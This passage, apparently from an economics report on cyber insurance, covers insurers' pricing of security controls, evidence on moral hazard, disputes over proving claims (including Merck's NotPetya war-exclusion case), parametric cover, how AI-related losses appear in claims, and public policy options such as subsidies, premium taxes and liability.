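Other insurers started with a firm's size and adjusted for its industry. One set a base rate of $5,000 for firms with up to $100 million in assets, then multiplied it by 0.85 for an accounting firm and 1.20 for a healthcare provider.

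The most detailed formulas also included security. One Californian insurer asked whether the firm had a written security policy and whether it reviewed and updated the policy at least once a year. The insurer multiplied part of the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were "yes", and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were "no". On a premium of $5,000, the answers could make a difference of $2,000. A firm could get the whole reduction by keeping a document up to date, but testing its backups every month would not change this factor.

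Woods and Moore note that 45 per cent of the price formulas in these filings did not include security at all. Some insurers told regulators that they had based their rates on those of their main competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues describe as using "someone else's guess."

The underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed offered discounts, but based them on an overall impression and couldn't put a value on any one control. Woods and Moore compare such discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which reward people who are already studying but persuade nobody to enrol. The discounts are also small compared with the cost of security. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a firm that would save $10,000 on its premium by investing $100,000.

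An insurer may have good reason not to offer more. It covers only part of a firm's loss, so a control usually saves the firm more than it saves the insurer, and a well-run firm will already have bought any control that pays for itself. The exception is protection that also makes other policyholders safer, the basis of the case for a single insurer. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this benefit to others, and Pain and Romanosky acknowledge that contracts designed to reward it are not yet in commercial use.

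The filings end in 2017, and they omit most of the policies whose prices states do not supervise. Insurers have probably become stricter since then. Anjali Nagrani of the modelling company CyberCube told Cybersecurity Dive that insurers now put more emphasis on security controls. The insurer Allianz describes turning away an airport that lacked a second login check for remote access and had weak backup management. The threat of refusal is a much stronger incentive than a small discount, but it gives a firm no reason to do more than the insurer requires.

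### Ning's study of a large broker's clients

The best evidence on more recent practice comes from Ning (2025), which Ning summarizes in Pain and Romanosky. Ning used data from one of the largest insurance brokers, covering US firms from 2019 to 2022. The data combine the firms' insurance purchases with their cyber incidents and their scores from outside security companies. Riskier firms were more likely to buy cover, whether risk was measured by past incidents or outside scores. Either riskier firms wanted insurance more, or insurers chose to sell to them at higher prices.

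To tell these explanations apart, Ning used surveys in which firms had rated their own security. With these, Ning could distinguish firms that intended to apply for cover from firms that obtained it, but the answers were complete enough only for 2021 and 2022. Firms that intended to apply tended to have had an incident or a fall in their outside score. A firm's rating of its own security significantly predicted whether it obtained cover, but its size and outside score did not. Insurers therefore seem to have relied on what applicants told them, even though outside scores may predict claims better.

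Scores had no meaningful effect on premiums either. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by capping cover, especially for large firms. Small firms that had recently suffered an incident got higher limits, which is hard to explain if insurers were using incidents to screen out bad risks.

Ning suggests that some insurers may not have had access to the scores, and others may have needed time to learn whether to trust them. The scores may also have had some influence even though the result was not statistically significant. But insurers were in a strong position in those two years, because high demand had pushed up prices. Woods and Moore's underwriters had hoped for such a market so that they could ask tougher questions. Prices have since fallen, which makes it harder for insurers to insist on better security.

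Ning found no evidence that buying insurance made firms riskier, measured by either their outside scores or their chance of an incident. This counts against strong moral hazard, though in theory there is reason to expect it when premiums barely respond to protection.

### Evidence that insurance replaces security

Oyima-Antseleve reaches the opposite conclusion about large listed US companies. The paper combines SecurityScorecard data from October 2022 to October 2023 with records of breaches from 2005 to 2018. Uninsured companies in the lower part of the spending range spent more on IT when their cyber risk was higher, but insured companies didn't spend significantly more. Insured companies were also riskier and suffered more attacks, which Oyima-Antseleve takes as a sign that insurance is replacing security.

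The spending figures are a weak basis for this conclusion. Companies rarely publish their IT budgets, so the paper uses research spending and general overheads, which include costs such as office salaries and advertising. If a company has overheads of $100 million and spends $1 million of that on security, doubling its security spending raises its overheads by only 1 per cent. Other changes in its costs could easily hide that increase.

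A simpler explanation for the higher risk of insured companies is that riskier firms are more likely to buy insurance. Suppose 100 firms each have an 8 per cent chance of a breach and another 100 each have a 2 per cent chance. If 70 of the riskier firms and 30 of the safer ones buy insurance, and none of them changes its security, the insured firms will have an average risk of 6.2 per cent and the uninsured ones 3.8 per cent. Ning found that riskier firms did tend to buy insurance more often.

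Oyima-Antseleve's main model adjusts for company size, profitability, growth, industry and year. It doesn't use an event that led some companies to insure for reasons unrelated to their risk, so it can't separate the effect of insurance from the reasons for buying it. Differences between companies that buy insurance and those that don't can also make insurance look protective. Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) reports that firms with stand-alone policies suffer fewer breaches, perhaps because careful managers buy both insurance and good security.

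Marsh's *MythBusters* deals with selection more directly. Marsh, an insurance broker, and the University of St. Gallen studied more than ten years of records from clients with revenue below $1 billion. They grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that later bought cyber insurance with those that never did. The two groups had similar rates of ransomware attacks before the purchase, and the researchers found no significant difference afterwards.

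| Study | Firms | Measure of risk or care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning | US firms in a large broker's data | Outside scores and incidents | No sign that insurance raised risk |
| Marsh | Clients with revenue below $1 billion | Ransomware attacks | No significant change after purchase |
| Oyima-Antseleve | Large listed US companies | Scores, breaches, overheads and research spending | Insured companies riskier, with no significant rise in spending |
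| Forrester | Larger organisations | Breaches | Fewer breaches with stand-alone cover |

Marsh's conclusion that buying cyber insurance does not increase the risk of ransomware is stronger than its evidence allows. If 2 per cent of firms suffer an attack each year, a rise to 2.5 per cent would be important but hard to detect. Marsh also earns money by selling cyber insurance. But insured firms probably have more reason than uninsured ones to tell their broker about an attack, which would make insurance look more dangerous than it is, so finding no increase is somewhat reassuring.

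Comparing firms before and after they buy insurance can miss some of the carelessness it causes, because firms tend to apply after an incident or a fall in their score, when they would probably have improved their security anyway. Marsh matched firms on earlier trends, which reduces this problem but can't remove it, because firms with the same history may have different plans. Ning's and Marsh's results are also not fully independent, since both came from the same university and used brokers' data.

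Neither study measured the size of losses. A firm that stops testing its backups is no more likely to suffer a breach, but it will take longer to recover from one. Ehrlich and Becker's theory most clearly predicts that insurance will replace self-insurance, meaning measures such as backups that reduce the size of a loss. The studies have therefore not yet tested for moral hazard where it is most likely. Marsh plans to examine the severity of losses.

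Even clear evidence that insured firms spend less on security would not prove that they spend too little, because a firm that insurance protects from ruin needs less security.

### What firms say insurance made them do

Several surveys suggest that insurance improves security. In one by Delinea, about 96 per cent of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover. In another by Sophos, 76 per cent had invested more in security to apply for cover. In a survey for the insurer At-Bay, more than 70 per cent of firms considered cyber cover important or critical and had increased their security spending over the past year. Delinea and Sophos sell security products and At-Bay sells insurance, so all three benefit if firms believe they need both.

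The answers show that applicants respond to insurers' requirements, which fits Ning's finding that insurers rely on what applicants report. But they don't show how many firms would have bought the same products anyway. Security spending can also rise for other reasons, such as a new law or a competitor's breach.

A firm that buys a security product to qualify for cover may not suffer fewer breaches. If 100 firms buy a product before approval, 60 may have already planned to, and ten of the other 40 may never set it up properly. The survey would then record 100 purchases, although insurance had improved protection at only 30 firms. Some of the attacks that those 30 avoided might also hit other firms. To find out whether breaches fell, researchers would need to compare these firms with similar ones that an insurer had not asked to buy anything.

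Claims data also make it hard to tell whether a security practice reduces claims or is just more common among careful firms. A Marsh study cited by Pain and Romanosky found that firms that regularly test their breach response plans make fewer breach-related claims. These tests can't keep an intruder out, although a quick response might keep a small loss below the deductible. Firms that run them are probably careful in other ways too.

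Many firms never use the help that comes with a policy. In a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included free risk management services, or were unaware that it did. Some policyholders also worry that what they tell an insurer will raise their next premium. QBE's figure is more credible than the others because it does not make the industry look good.

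The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh studied insurers' services, drawing on industry conferences, training webinars and marketing material. According to Woods and Moore, Talesh found that firms greatly appreciate these services, and described insurers as self-styled "quarterbacks of data breach response". But much of this evidence came from insurers describing their own work, and Talesh accepted that it was too early to conclude that the services have a net benefit.

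The case for services after a breach is stronger than for services before one. All nine underwriters thought post-breach services reduced losses. The lawyers, investigators and other crisis specialists who provide them account for about 52 per cent of claims costs, according to figures that Pain and Romanosky cite. An insurer can see what an investigation costs and negotiate the price in advance, but it can't easily count the breaches that better security prevented. The insurer may also choose a response firm for its low price rather than its quality, and the policyholder then bears any uninsured damage from a slow recovery.

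### Which case the market resembles

On this evidence, today's market is closer to the case in which insurers can't observe protection. Insurers see some of it, but they use this information mainly to decide whom to insure, what to require and how much cover to sell, and premiums respond to it weakly. In the earlier example with losses that are hard to prove, insurance and protection were complements only if the premium reflected about 96 per cent of the change in expected claims. No premium response in the filings or in Ning's results is close to that.

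Minimum requirements can still make a large difference. Suppose the insurer in the two-firm example can verify only the first 40 dollars of security spending, such as login checks and patches, and requires it as a condition of cover. A fully insured firm then spends exactly 40 dollars, its chance of a breach is 4.0 per cent, and its total cost is about 80 dollars. That is close to the 76 dollars it would pay if the insurer could verify all its spending, and less than the 94 dollars that cautious firms paid when insurers could verify none and sold partial cover.

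However, if the insurer can verify only the first 20 dollars, the total cost with full cover is about 128 dollars. The insurer would do better to sell less cover, so that the firm bears more of its own loss. Whether requirements are enough therefore depends on how much of the useful work they include and whether firms keep doing it after the policy starts.

The answer also varies with firm size. A small business that pays a flat rate for a little cyber cover is very close to the unobserved case, although it bears any loss above its low limit. A specialist insurer may constantly monitor a small business's internet-facing systems. It then has the information the observable case requires for those systems, but it mostly responds with warnings and conditions instead of finely adjusting the price.

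Insurers can learn more about a large firm because its premium is big enough to pay for meetings and tests. But a large firm also has more systems and suppliers to check, and insurers limit its cover rather than rely on what they learn. A firm with $10 million of cover and a worst-case loss of $100 million would bear $90 million of that loss itself. This exposure probably does more than the insurer to keep the firm careful.

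Whatever a firm's size, insurers can most easily observe whether it patches its public systems, but they can see little of whether it tests its backups or how it handles exceptions to login rules.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Sasha Romanosky, in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers identify the best security*, proposes matching firms' application answers with their later claims to find out which controls matter and how much. In *Tackling Ransomware*, the broker Aon has begun to compare missing controls with claims. Insurers would also need to know what failed in each breach, but investigators sometimes avoid writing formal reports because these could be used against the firm in court. Insurers can learn only slowly from past claims alone. If firms have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, 90 per cent of them will have a clean record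 after five years, but so will 82 per cent of firms with twice that risk.

Matching answers to claims would show which firms are safer, but not whether insurance made them so. An insurer could test its own influence by offering larger discounts or closer monitoring to randomly chosen policyholders and comparing their later losses with those of other policyholders. To test the effect of insurance itself, researchers need firms that gained or lost cover for reasons unrelated to their own risk. Some firms buy a policy only because a customer's contract requires it, though such contracts may also require better security. The 2017 tax reform, which slowed the growth of cyber premiums at some insurers, may have left firms that depended on those insurers with less cover. If so, researchers could check whether those firms then spent more on security, tested their backups more often and recovered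 faster from breaches.

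## Why cyber losses are hard to prove and what follows

Insurers can learn from claims only if firms make them and can prove them. A firm has to show that a breach happened, that the breach caused its loss and how large the loss was, and the policy has to cover the cause. A claim can fail on any of these four points. In the earlier model, firms bought less cover because some claims failed for lack of proof.

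### One claim, from infection to court

In June 2017 the NotPetya worm infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, according to Carrier Management. The New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) sets out the claim's history.

Merck could easily prove the breach because the worm infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and displayed a ransom demand. But more than ten weeks earlier, the attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting program that delivered the worm. They used the program's updates to send instructions to customers' machines and collect information, disguising this traffic as routine update checks. If they had only copied files and left, Merck might never have known it had anything to claim for.

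Causation was less simple. One clause covered interruption losses only if they resulted directly from a failure of Merck's computer equipment, and only if that failure was the direct result of a malicious act "directed at" Merck. A production line that stops when its computers fail meets the first condition, but if a customer buys from a rival three months later, it is harder to prove that the attack was the reason. The second condition is hard to meet for any victim of a worm, which can spread beyond its intended targets. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) counts Merck among the companies that suffered collateral damage from NotPetya. However, Merck's policies also treated corrupted data as physical damage, whether or not the attack was aimed at Merck. The insurers' appeal concerned a different clause.

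The policies paid the "Actual Loss Sustained" plus extra expenses, above a deductible of $150 million. To calculate an interruption loss, someone has to estimate what the firm would have sold without the attack. Suppose a manufacturer expected to sell $100 million of goods in a month and sold only $60 million. It saved $10 million on materials and later recovered $15 million of the missing sales, so it lost $15 million. If the insurer thinks the firm would have sold only $90 million, the loss is $5 million, so a 10% lower forecast reduces the claim by two thirds.

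The last question is whether the policy covers the cause. Under New Jersey law, the policyholder generally has to show that a claim falls within the policy's basic terms, and the insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies. This rule helped Merck because its "all-risk" policies covered every cause they didn't exclude. According to French (2022), in *Five Approaches to Insuring Cyber Risks*, cyber policies usually cover only the causes they list, so the firm must first prove that one of them caused its loss. French adds that hundreds of insurers use their own wording, which courts have seldom interpreted. Even if both sides agree on the facts of the breach, they can't be sure what a clause covers.

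### War exclusions after NotPetya

Merck's insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Merck disputed this. The worm had also struck Russian companies, including Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer, so the list of victims was not enough to identify who had sent it.

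In December 2021 the trial judge ruled for Merck without deciding who was responsible for the attack. The judge reasoned that insurers had kept virtually the same exclusion for many years despite knowing that cyber attacks were becoming more common, so Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. On appeal, a trade association of insurers argued that the exclusion's plain meaning covered any unfriendly act by a state. A group of international lawyers replied that "hostilities" had long meant the use of armed force between rival states. In May 2023 the Appellate Division sided with Merck, holding that the exclusion required military action.

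Nearly six years after the attack, many insurers had settled, but eight were still disputing $699 million, almost 40 per cent of Merck's total cover. A firm with less money might not have survived the wait, or might have accepted a much smaller settlement.

Insurers had already begun to rewrite their exclusions. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a market in which separate syndicates sell insurance, issued a bulletin requiring cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed cyber attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. The rule applied to stand-alone cyber policies from March 2023, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, explained in a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), that the aim was to help the market manage systemic risk. The exclusions were therefore meant to limit accumulation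 risk as well as clarify the wording.

Lloyd's also expected clearer wording to reduce disputes. *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) reports that some observers expected more disputes, because it is hard to establish whether a state was behind an attack. The judge could avoid that question under Merck's policies, but the whole claim may depend on it when an exclusion names state-backed attacks.

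This uncertainty can cost a firm money even if the dispute never goes to court. Suppose an attack costs a fully insured firm $10 million. Both sides think the insurer has a 60 per cent chance of proving that a state was behind it, and a trial would cost each of them $1 million. The firm can expect to gain $3 million from a trial, and the insurer to spend $5 million. They will probably settle for something in between, so the firm recovers at most half of a fully documented loss.

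DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some syndicates also complained that the 2022 rule made them uncompetitive, since insurers outside Lloyd's didn't have to follow it. Turk's bulletin of May 2024 updated the requirements to reflect the clauses that insurers had since adopted. The Lloyd's Market Association's list, *Cyber war clauses*, sorts clauses that meet the requirements into several types, and Simmons & Simmons finds many different versions in use. Because the wording varies, insurers might pay only one of two firms that suffer the same loss in the same attack and have the same evidence.

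### Why a firm may not claim at all

A firm may choose not to claim even for a loss it can fully prove. Claiming requires telling people outside the firm about the breach, and customers and investors may find out. If they conclude that the firm's security is poor, the firm may lose more from their reaction than the insurer pays.

This argument could explain why demand for cyber insurance was weak in the 2000s. Forecasters had expected US premiums to reach $2.5 billion by 2005, but an estimate for 2008 put them at $450 million. Cover can be worth less to a firm than it appears, even if the insurer knows the exact size of every loss. The usual explanations were instead that insurers had little data and charged too much.

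The argument applies to breaches that exploit a weakness particular to the firm and that outsiders have not discovered. If a virus strikes thousands of firms at once, investors don't blame any one of them, so claiming does no further harm. If a breach is already public, the harm has been done. In the remaining cases, the firm will claim only if its loss exceeds

D + m × Y,

where D is the deductible, m is the chance that a claim makes the breach known and Y is what the publicity would cost.

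Suppose a firm's deductible is $50,000, and the publicity from a claim has a 20 per cent chance of causing $1 million of further losses. The expected cost of that publicity is $200,000, so the firm will claim only for losses above $250,000. For a loss of $200,000, the insurer would pay $150,000, which is less than the expected cost of publicity, so the firm would not claim.

Suppose this firm has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, and a breach is equally likely to cost any amount up to $500,000. If the firm claimed whenever the contract allowed, the insurer would pay an average of $10,125 a year. If the firm could keep half its breaches quiet, the average payout would fall to $9,125. After subtracting the expected cost of the publicity its claims would bring, the policy is worth only $6,625 to the firm, apart from any value it places on reducing risk.

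An insurer that noticed the unclaimed losses could cut the premium by $1,000. Most of the gap would remain, because the publicity from a claim would still hurt the firm. The insurer could also cover the loss of reputation, but it would have to measure how many customers left because of the breach. Keeping the claim confidential may be easier. Cyber policies often pay for a lawyer who can help keep an investigation legally privileged, as Pain and Romanosky describe. Laws that require firms to report incidents can also make publicity less of a reason not to claim, if they make the breach public anyway.

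Some firms seem reluctant to disclose breaches. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey of cybersecurity leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in which 71 per cent said they might not report a data breach. The main reasons included fear of reputational or financial harm if the news became public (44 per cent) and fear of a bad reaction from senior management (40 per cent). But the survey didn't ask specifically about insurance claims, and ransomware that stops a company's operations is hard to hide. Fear of disclosure probably matters most for quiet data thefts with moderate costs, and the growth of the cyber insurance market since 2008 shows that it doesn't deter every buyer.

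### How often losses fall within cover

Most losses that firms report to insurers appear to be covered. The broker Willis analysed 4,650 cyber claims in more than 90 countries and found that 92 per cent of notifications of potentially covered losses fell within the policy. Pain and Romanosky compare this with British insurers' acceptance rates of more than 90 per cent for motor claims, about 70 per cent for home insurance and closer to 50 per cent for legal insurance. The comparison is rough because a loss can fall within a policy without leading to a payment, for instance if it is smaller than the deductible.

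The Willis figure measures the share of notifications accepted, which can differ greatly from the share of losses covered. If 92 firms with losses of $100,000 each are covered and eight with losses of $10 million each are not, the acceptance rate is 92 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of the losses are covered. Merck's dispute over the war exclusion would count as a single notification, however much money was at stake. The figure also excludes firms that didn't report their loss or knew that their policy didn't cover it.

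Pain and Romanosky also compare payouts with the cost of incidents in the United States, Canada and Britain. For small and medium-sized firms, the average payout was close to 70 per cent of the average cost. This gives a better idea of how much firms recover, but not of how much of the shortfall is due to deductibles and policy limits rather than failures of proof. Because the figures come from a study of claims, they also leave out the cost of breaches that were never reported to an insurer.

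The broker's finding is good evidence that insurers don't routinely reject cyber claims, but weaker evidence that a firm can expect full compensation, especially for lost sales or damage to its reputation.

### Paying a fixed sum instead

An insurance policy can avoid disputes over the size of a loss by fixing the payment in advance. With agreed-value cover, the firm and the insurer decide beforehand what an hour or a day of interruption is worth. Parametric cover pays when a measurable event occurs, such as a cloud outage longer than a set number of hours. Pain and Romanosky recommend both for business interruption.

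A hypothetical firm loses $20,000 for every hour it can't trade. A conventional policy covers interruptions after the first eight hours, but the firm can document only three quarters of its loss. A parametric policy pays $200,000 if the firm's cloud provider is down for more than six hours.

| Event | Actual loss | Conventional policy pays | Parametric policy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage of 5 hours | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
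| Cloud outage of 10 hours | $200,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Cloud outage of 30 hours | $600,000 | $330,000 | $200,000 |
| Cloud outage of 10 hours, but the firm switches to a backup after 1 hour | $20,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Failure of the firm's own systems for 30 hours | $600,000 | $330,000 | $0 |

The difference between the payment and the actual loss is called basis risk. A firm can receive nothing after a serious loss, or far more than it lost. For a cautious firm, a trigger that misses one loss in five is much like a claim that fails one time in five for lack of proof, and both are reasons to buy less cover.

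Parametric cover encourages self-insurance more than conventional cover does. Switching to a backup saves the firm $180,000 in the 10-hour outage. Under the conventional policy, the firm would also lose the $30,000 payment by switching, so the backup is worth only $150,000. The parametric payment stays the same, so the firm keeps the full $180,000. There is also little moral hazard, because the firm can't make a large cloud provider fail. If the trigger were a failure of the firm's own computers, the firm would have less reason to prevent one.

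A fixed payment, like a policy limit, doesn't remove accumulation risk, because all policies with the same trigger pay out at the same time. It may increase that risk, because firms with little or no loss would also be paid.

### Losses that may involve AI

Insurers wrote some policies before they considered AI, so it is again unclear whether those policies cover AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined insurers' filings, incident databases and lawsuits for a study published in September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group has policies that do neither.

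The exclusions can be very broad. One from the insurer Berkley applies to the use and development of AI, staff training and a company's public statements about AI. An executive could lose cover for exaggerating what the company's AI can do or for disclosing too little about it. By contrast, Munich Re covers losses from errors, bias and poor performance in AI systems. Coalition covers certain AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including those that use deepfakes.

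RAND inferred the size of the silent group by elimination, so its finding doesn't show how insurers would treat an actual claim. RAND concludes that cover is possible when a policy is silent, but that disputes are more likely. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. They argue that several existing kinds of liability policy already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Both views can be right, since a firm may have to fight for payment even when its policy covers the loss. The war exclusion in Merck's policies didn't mention cyber attacks, and Merck won only after years in court.

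Insurers also struggle to tell which losses involve AI. Businesses ranked AI as their second-largest risk in Allianz's 2026 survey, yet AI would not make the top 20 causes of loss in claims data. Insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, according to a November 2026 Allianz report described in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Employees may use AI tools without approval and leave no record of it. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a "grey area" in which AI's involvement is difficult or impossible to prove.

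The head of AI claims at Allianz says the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". That may be true, but losses that nobody can trace to AI are weak evidence of how many AI losses have occurred. Allianz also sells insurance against many of these risks.

A firm can often be paid without proving whether AI was involved in its loss. If a policy covers email fraud, the firm doesn't need to know whether a person or a language model wrote the message. Proof matters when a policy treats AI differently. Under the rule that the Appellate Division applied to Merck, an insurer relying on an AI exclusion would have to prove that the exclusion applied, while a firm with cover only for AI losses would have to prove that its loss was an AI loss. Mentioning AI in a policy can therefore clarify what the policy is meant to cover but create a new dispute about what happened.

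Even when everyone knows a firm used AI, it may be unclear how much AI contributed to the loss. Allianz handled a claim from a large retailer whose supply chain platform failed in a cyber-related outage. AI had not caused the outage, but the retailer relied on it for forecasting, stock control and warehouse work. Its distribution centres had to switch to paper, which led to wrong items, stock errors and delays. Allianz's head of AI claims thought dependence on AI had contributed more to the loss than the outage. An insurer that covered the outage but excluded AI losses would have to divide the loss between the two, although neither alone would have cost the retailer as much.

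## Which public measures fit which failure

A measure that corrects one failure can leave another untouched or make it worse, so a government has to know which failure it faces before choosing a measure. For example, clearer wording in insurance policies would help firms recover their own losses, but it would not make them account for the harm their breaches do to others. The government also has to be able to observe whatever the measure depends on.

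| Measure | Failure it corrects | What the authority must observe | Who pays first | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for protection | Externality | Real security spending | Taxpayers | Firms relabel other spending as security |
| Tax on premiums | Harm to others when insured firms take less care | Premiums | Buyers of insurance | Firms buy too little cover |
| Subsidy for insurance | Cover that costs too much | Policies sold | Taxpayers | Firms protect themselves less |
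| Required standards | Neglect, and the externality for controls on the list | Whether firms use the controls | Regulated firms | Some firms buy controls they don't need |
| Liability | Externality | Where a breach began and what it cost | The firm at fault | The firm can't pay, or the case costs too much |
| Incident reporting | Firms ignore the value of their information to others | Whether a breach happened | Firms that report | Duplicate work, or firms that avoid looking |

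### Paying for protection or requiring it

A government that can't verify security spending can still pay a share of what firms report, but the result depends heavily on how the scheme is designed. In the earlier example of two connected firms, a subsidy of one third raises each firm's spending from 46 to the planner's 54, but only if the firm receives another 33 cents for every extra dollar of real protection.

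Suppose the government pays a third of each firm's security spending but, to protect its budget, subsidizes only the first 60 dollars. Suppose also that firms can describe ordinary computer purchases as security. A firm that spends 46 dollars on protection relabels another 14 dollars of purchases, reaches the cap and collects 20 dollars. Spending more on protection would not increase its subsidy, so it still spends 46. Without the cap it would spend 54, but the government would also pay a third of everything it relabelled.

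The alternative is to require a few controls that an inspector can check. This takes little public money, but it works only if the government requires something the firm would not have bought anyway. If the government can check only the first 40 dollars of protection, the rule changes nothing for an uninsured firm that already spends 46. It matters a lot for a fully insured firm whose insurer can't see its protection, because that firm would otherwise spend nothing. Basic requirements therefore do more to reduce moral hazard and plain neglect than to correct the externality.

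The service provider's login system is a better target for a rule, because an inspector can easily check it and the provider would not buy it unless required to. The system costs $150,000 a year and saves the provider $60,000, so the rule would cost the provider $90,000 a year. If the provider passed that cost on, each of its 40 customers would pay $2,250 more and save $15,000 in expected losses. A subsidy would have to cover at least 60 per cent of the price to get the provider to buy the system.

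The same rule would be wasteful for a provider with four customers, because the system would be worth $60,000 to the provider and $60,000 to its customers, which together is less than it costs. The system breaks even at six customers. A government could exempt providers with fewer than six, or it could offer every provider $15,000 per customer to install the system and let each one decide. Either way, it needs a rough estimate of what a breach costs the customers.

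Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is an example of the short, checkable list. It certifies that an organisation has five basic types of control, including firewalls, software updates and limits on who can log in to what. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that the scheme continues to grow. The government has said that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. That figure probably exaggerates the scheme's effect, since careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate.

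### Wider insurance or a tax on premiums

Officials have been interested in cyber insurance for at least a decade. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* cites 2015 US Senate hearings on the market and European work on what insurance could contribute under the first Network and Information Security Directive. Pain and Romanosky now call for coordinated action by insurers, technology companies and governments to increase take-up, especially among small firms.

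*Cyber Security Risk Management*, by contrast, finds that subsidising insurance doesn't help when insurers can observe firms' protection. When insurers can't observe it, which is closer to today's market, the paper recommends taxing premiums.

Supporters of wider cover can reply that insurance exists to spread risk and pay for recovery, regardless of its effect on security. The example of two cautious firms shows how much these benefits are worth. Total cost includes the monetary value of the risk a firm still bears.

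| Arrangement | Spending on protection | Chance of a breach | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 68 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Insurance, protection unseen | 37 | 4.6% | 94 |
| The same insurance with a premium tax | 48 | 2.7% | 90 |

So the reply is correct but incomplete. In this example, firms are better off with insurance even though it makes breaches more than four times as likely. With the tax, they still insure about 39 per cent of their potential loss.

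But the table includes only the two firms' costs. Suppose each breach also harms other people, such as patients or customers who can't claim. If that harm exceeds about 137 per breach, or 14 per cent of a firm's own loss, the untaxed insurance market is worse for society as a whole than no insurance. With the tax, the threshold is about 550.

The model also leaves out what insurance does after a breach. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* notes that most economic models assume a firm pays to limit its losses before an incident, as it does when it installs sprinklers. With a cyber attack, much of the useful work happens afterward. If the response specialists provided with a policy cut the average loss by a tenth, they would save an insured firm in the table about 4.6 a year, slightly more than the tax does.

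Faster recovery is a good reason to let firms buy insurance, but a weaker reason to subsidise it. A firm that recovers faster gets most of the benefit itself and should be willing to pay for it. A subsidy makes more sense if many others depend on the firm's recovery, as hospitals depended on Change Healthcare. It also makes more sense if the firm underestimates its risk, although better information might correct that more cheaply.

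Policymakers can also promote cover without weakening protection by tying it to controls that someone has checked. Pain and Romanosky propose that insurers and governments agree on common basic security standards as a condition of cover. Cyber Essentials already does something similar on a small scale by offering £25,000 of cyber cover at no extra charge to British organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and certify all their systems. In the earlier example, a fully insured firm that had to spend 40 on verifiable controls had a total cost of about 80, lower than any row in the table above.

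A premium tax has practical drawbacks that the model doesn't include. Small firms, few of which have any cyber cover, would be the most likely to drop it. Insurers would also have fewer claims from which to learn which controls work. And a firm that pays tax on a full policy might switch to a cheap endorsement on its property policy, where the tax authority would find it harder to separate out the cyber premium. These drawbacks make it doubtful that a high tax would work as well as in the example, but they don't justify a plain premium subsidy, which would lower both the price of cover and what carelessness costs a firm.

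### Making firms pay for the harm they cause

Liability requires no taxpayer money and lets each firm choose how to prevent harm. In theory, it can bring a firm's security almost exactly to the socially optimal level, but only if someone can trace the breach and the firm can pay the damages.

Suppose the service provider has $3 million in assets. A breach costs it $2 million directly, which leaves $1 million for customers who have lost $20 million. Liability therefore makes the provider count only $1 million of their losses. Cutting the chance of a breach from 5 to 2 per cent saves it $60,000 on its own losses and $30,000 on its customers', so it still won't spend $150,000 on the login system.

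Compulsory liability insurance could solve this if the insurer can see what the provider does about security and set the premium accordingly. If the provider had to carry $20 million of cover on those terms, the system would save it $660,000 a year. With a flat premium, customers would still be compensated, but the provider would have no more reason to prevent the breach than before.

Courts can also avoid part of the tracing problem with a standard of due care. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) describes a proposal by Varian under which a firm pays a penalty after an incident only if it had invested less than a set level. A court then has to judge the firm's security rather than every link between the breach and the harm. Since 2018, a related rule in Ohio has given firms a defence against data breach claims if their security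 programmes follow a recognised standard.

Due care also gives a stronger incentive than ordinary liability. If the provider bought the login system, it would escape liability altogether and save 5 per cent of $1 million instead of 3 per cent, so the system would be worth $110,000 to it. That is still too little, so due care doesn't help much against a firm with few assets.

Software makers have long borne little of the cost of flaws in their products. Khalid's *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* gives the example of the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software, in which intruders used four previously unknown flaws to break into more than 30,000 US organisations. Khalid cites an estimate that customers lost $2.5 billion, while Microsoft mainly suffered damage to its reputation and paid for patches. This is a large externality, but the four flaws don't by themselves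 show that Microsoft had spent too little on finding them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly changes this. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a maker can owe compensation without being negligent. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury and for damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. The provider's 40 business customers would still have to rely on contracts and negligence law.

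### Why firms won't volunteer to pay for spillovers

The most direct way to correct an externality is to charge each firm for the harm it causes, or pay it for the protection it gives to others. La points out that the regulator then has to measure those effects. Naghizadeh and Liu looked for a scheme that would not require the regulator to have that information.

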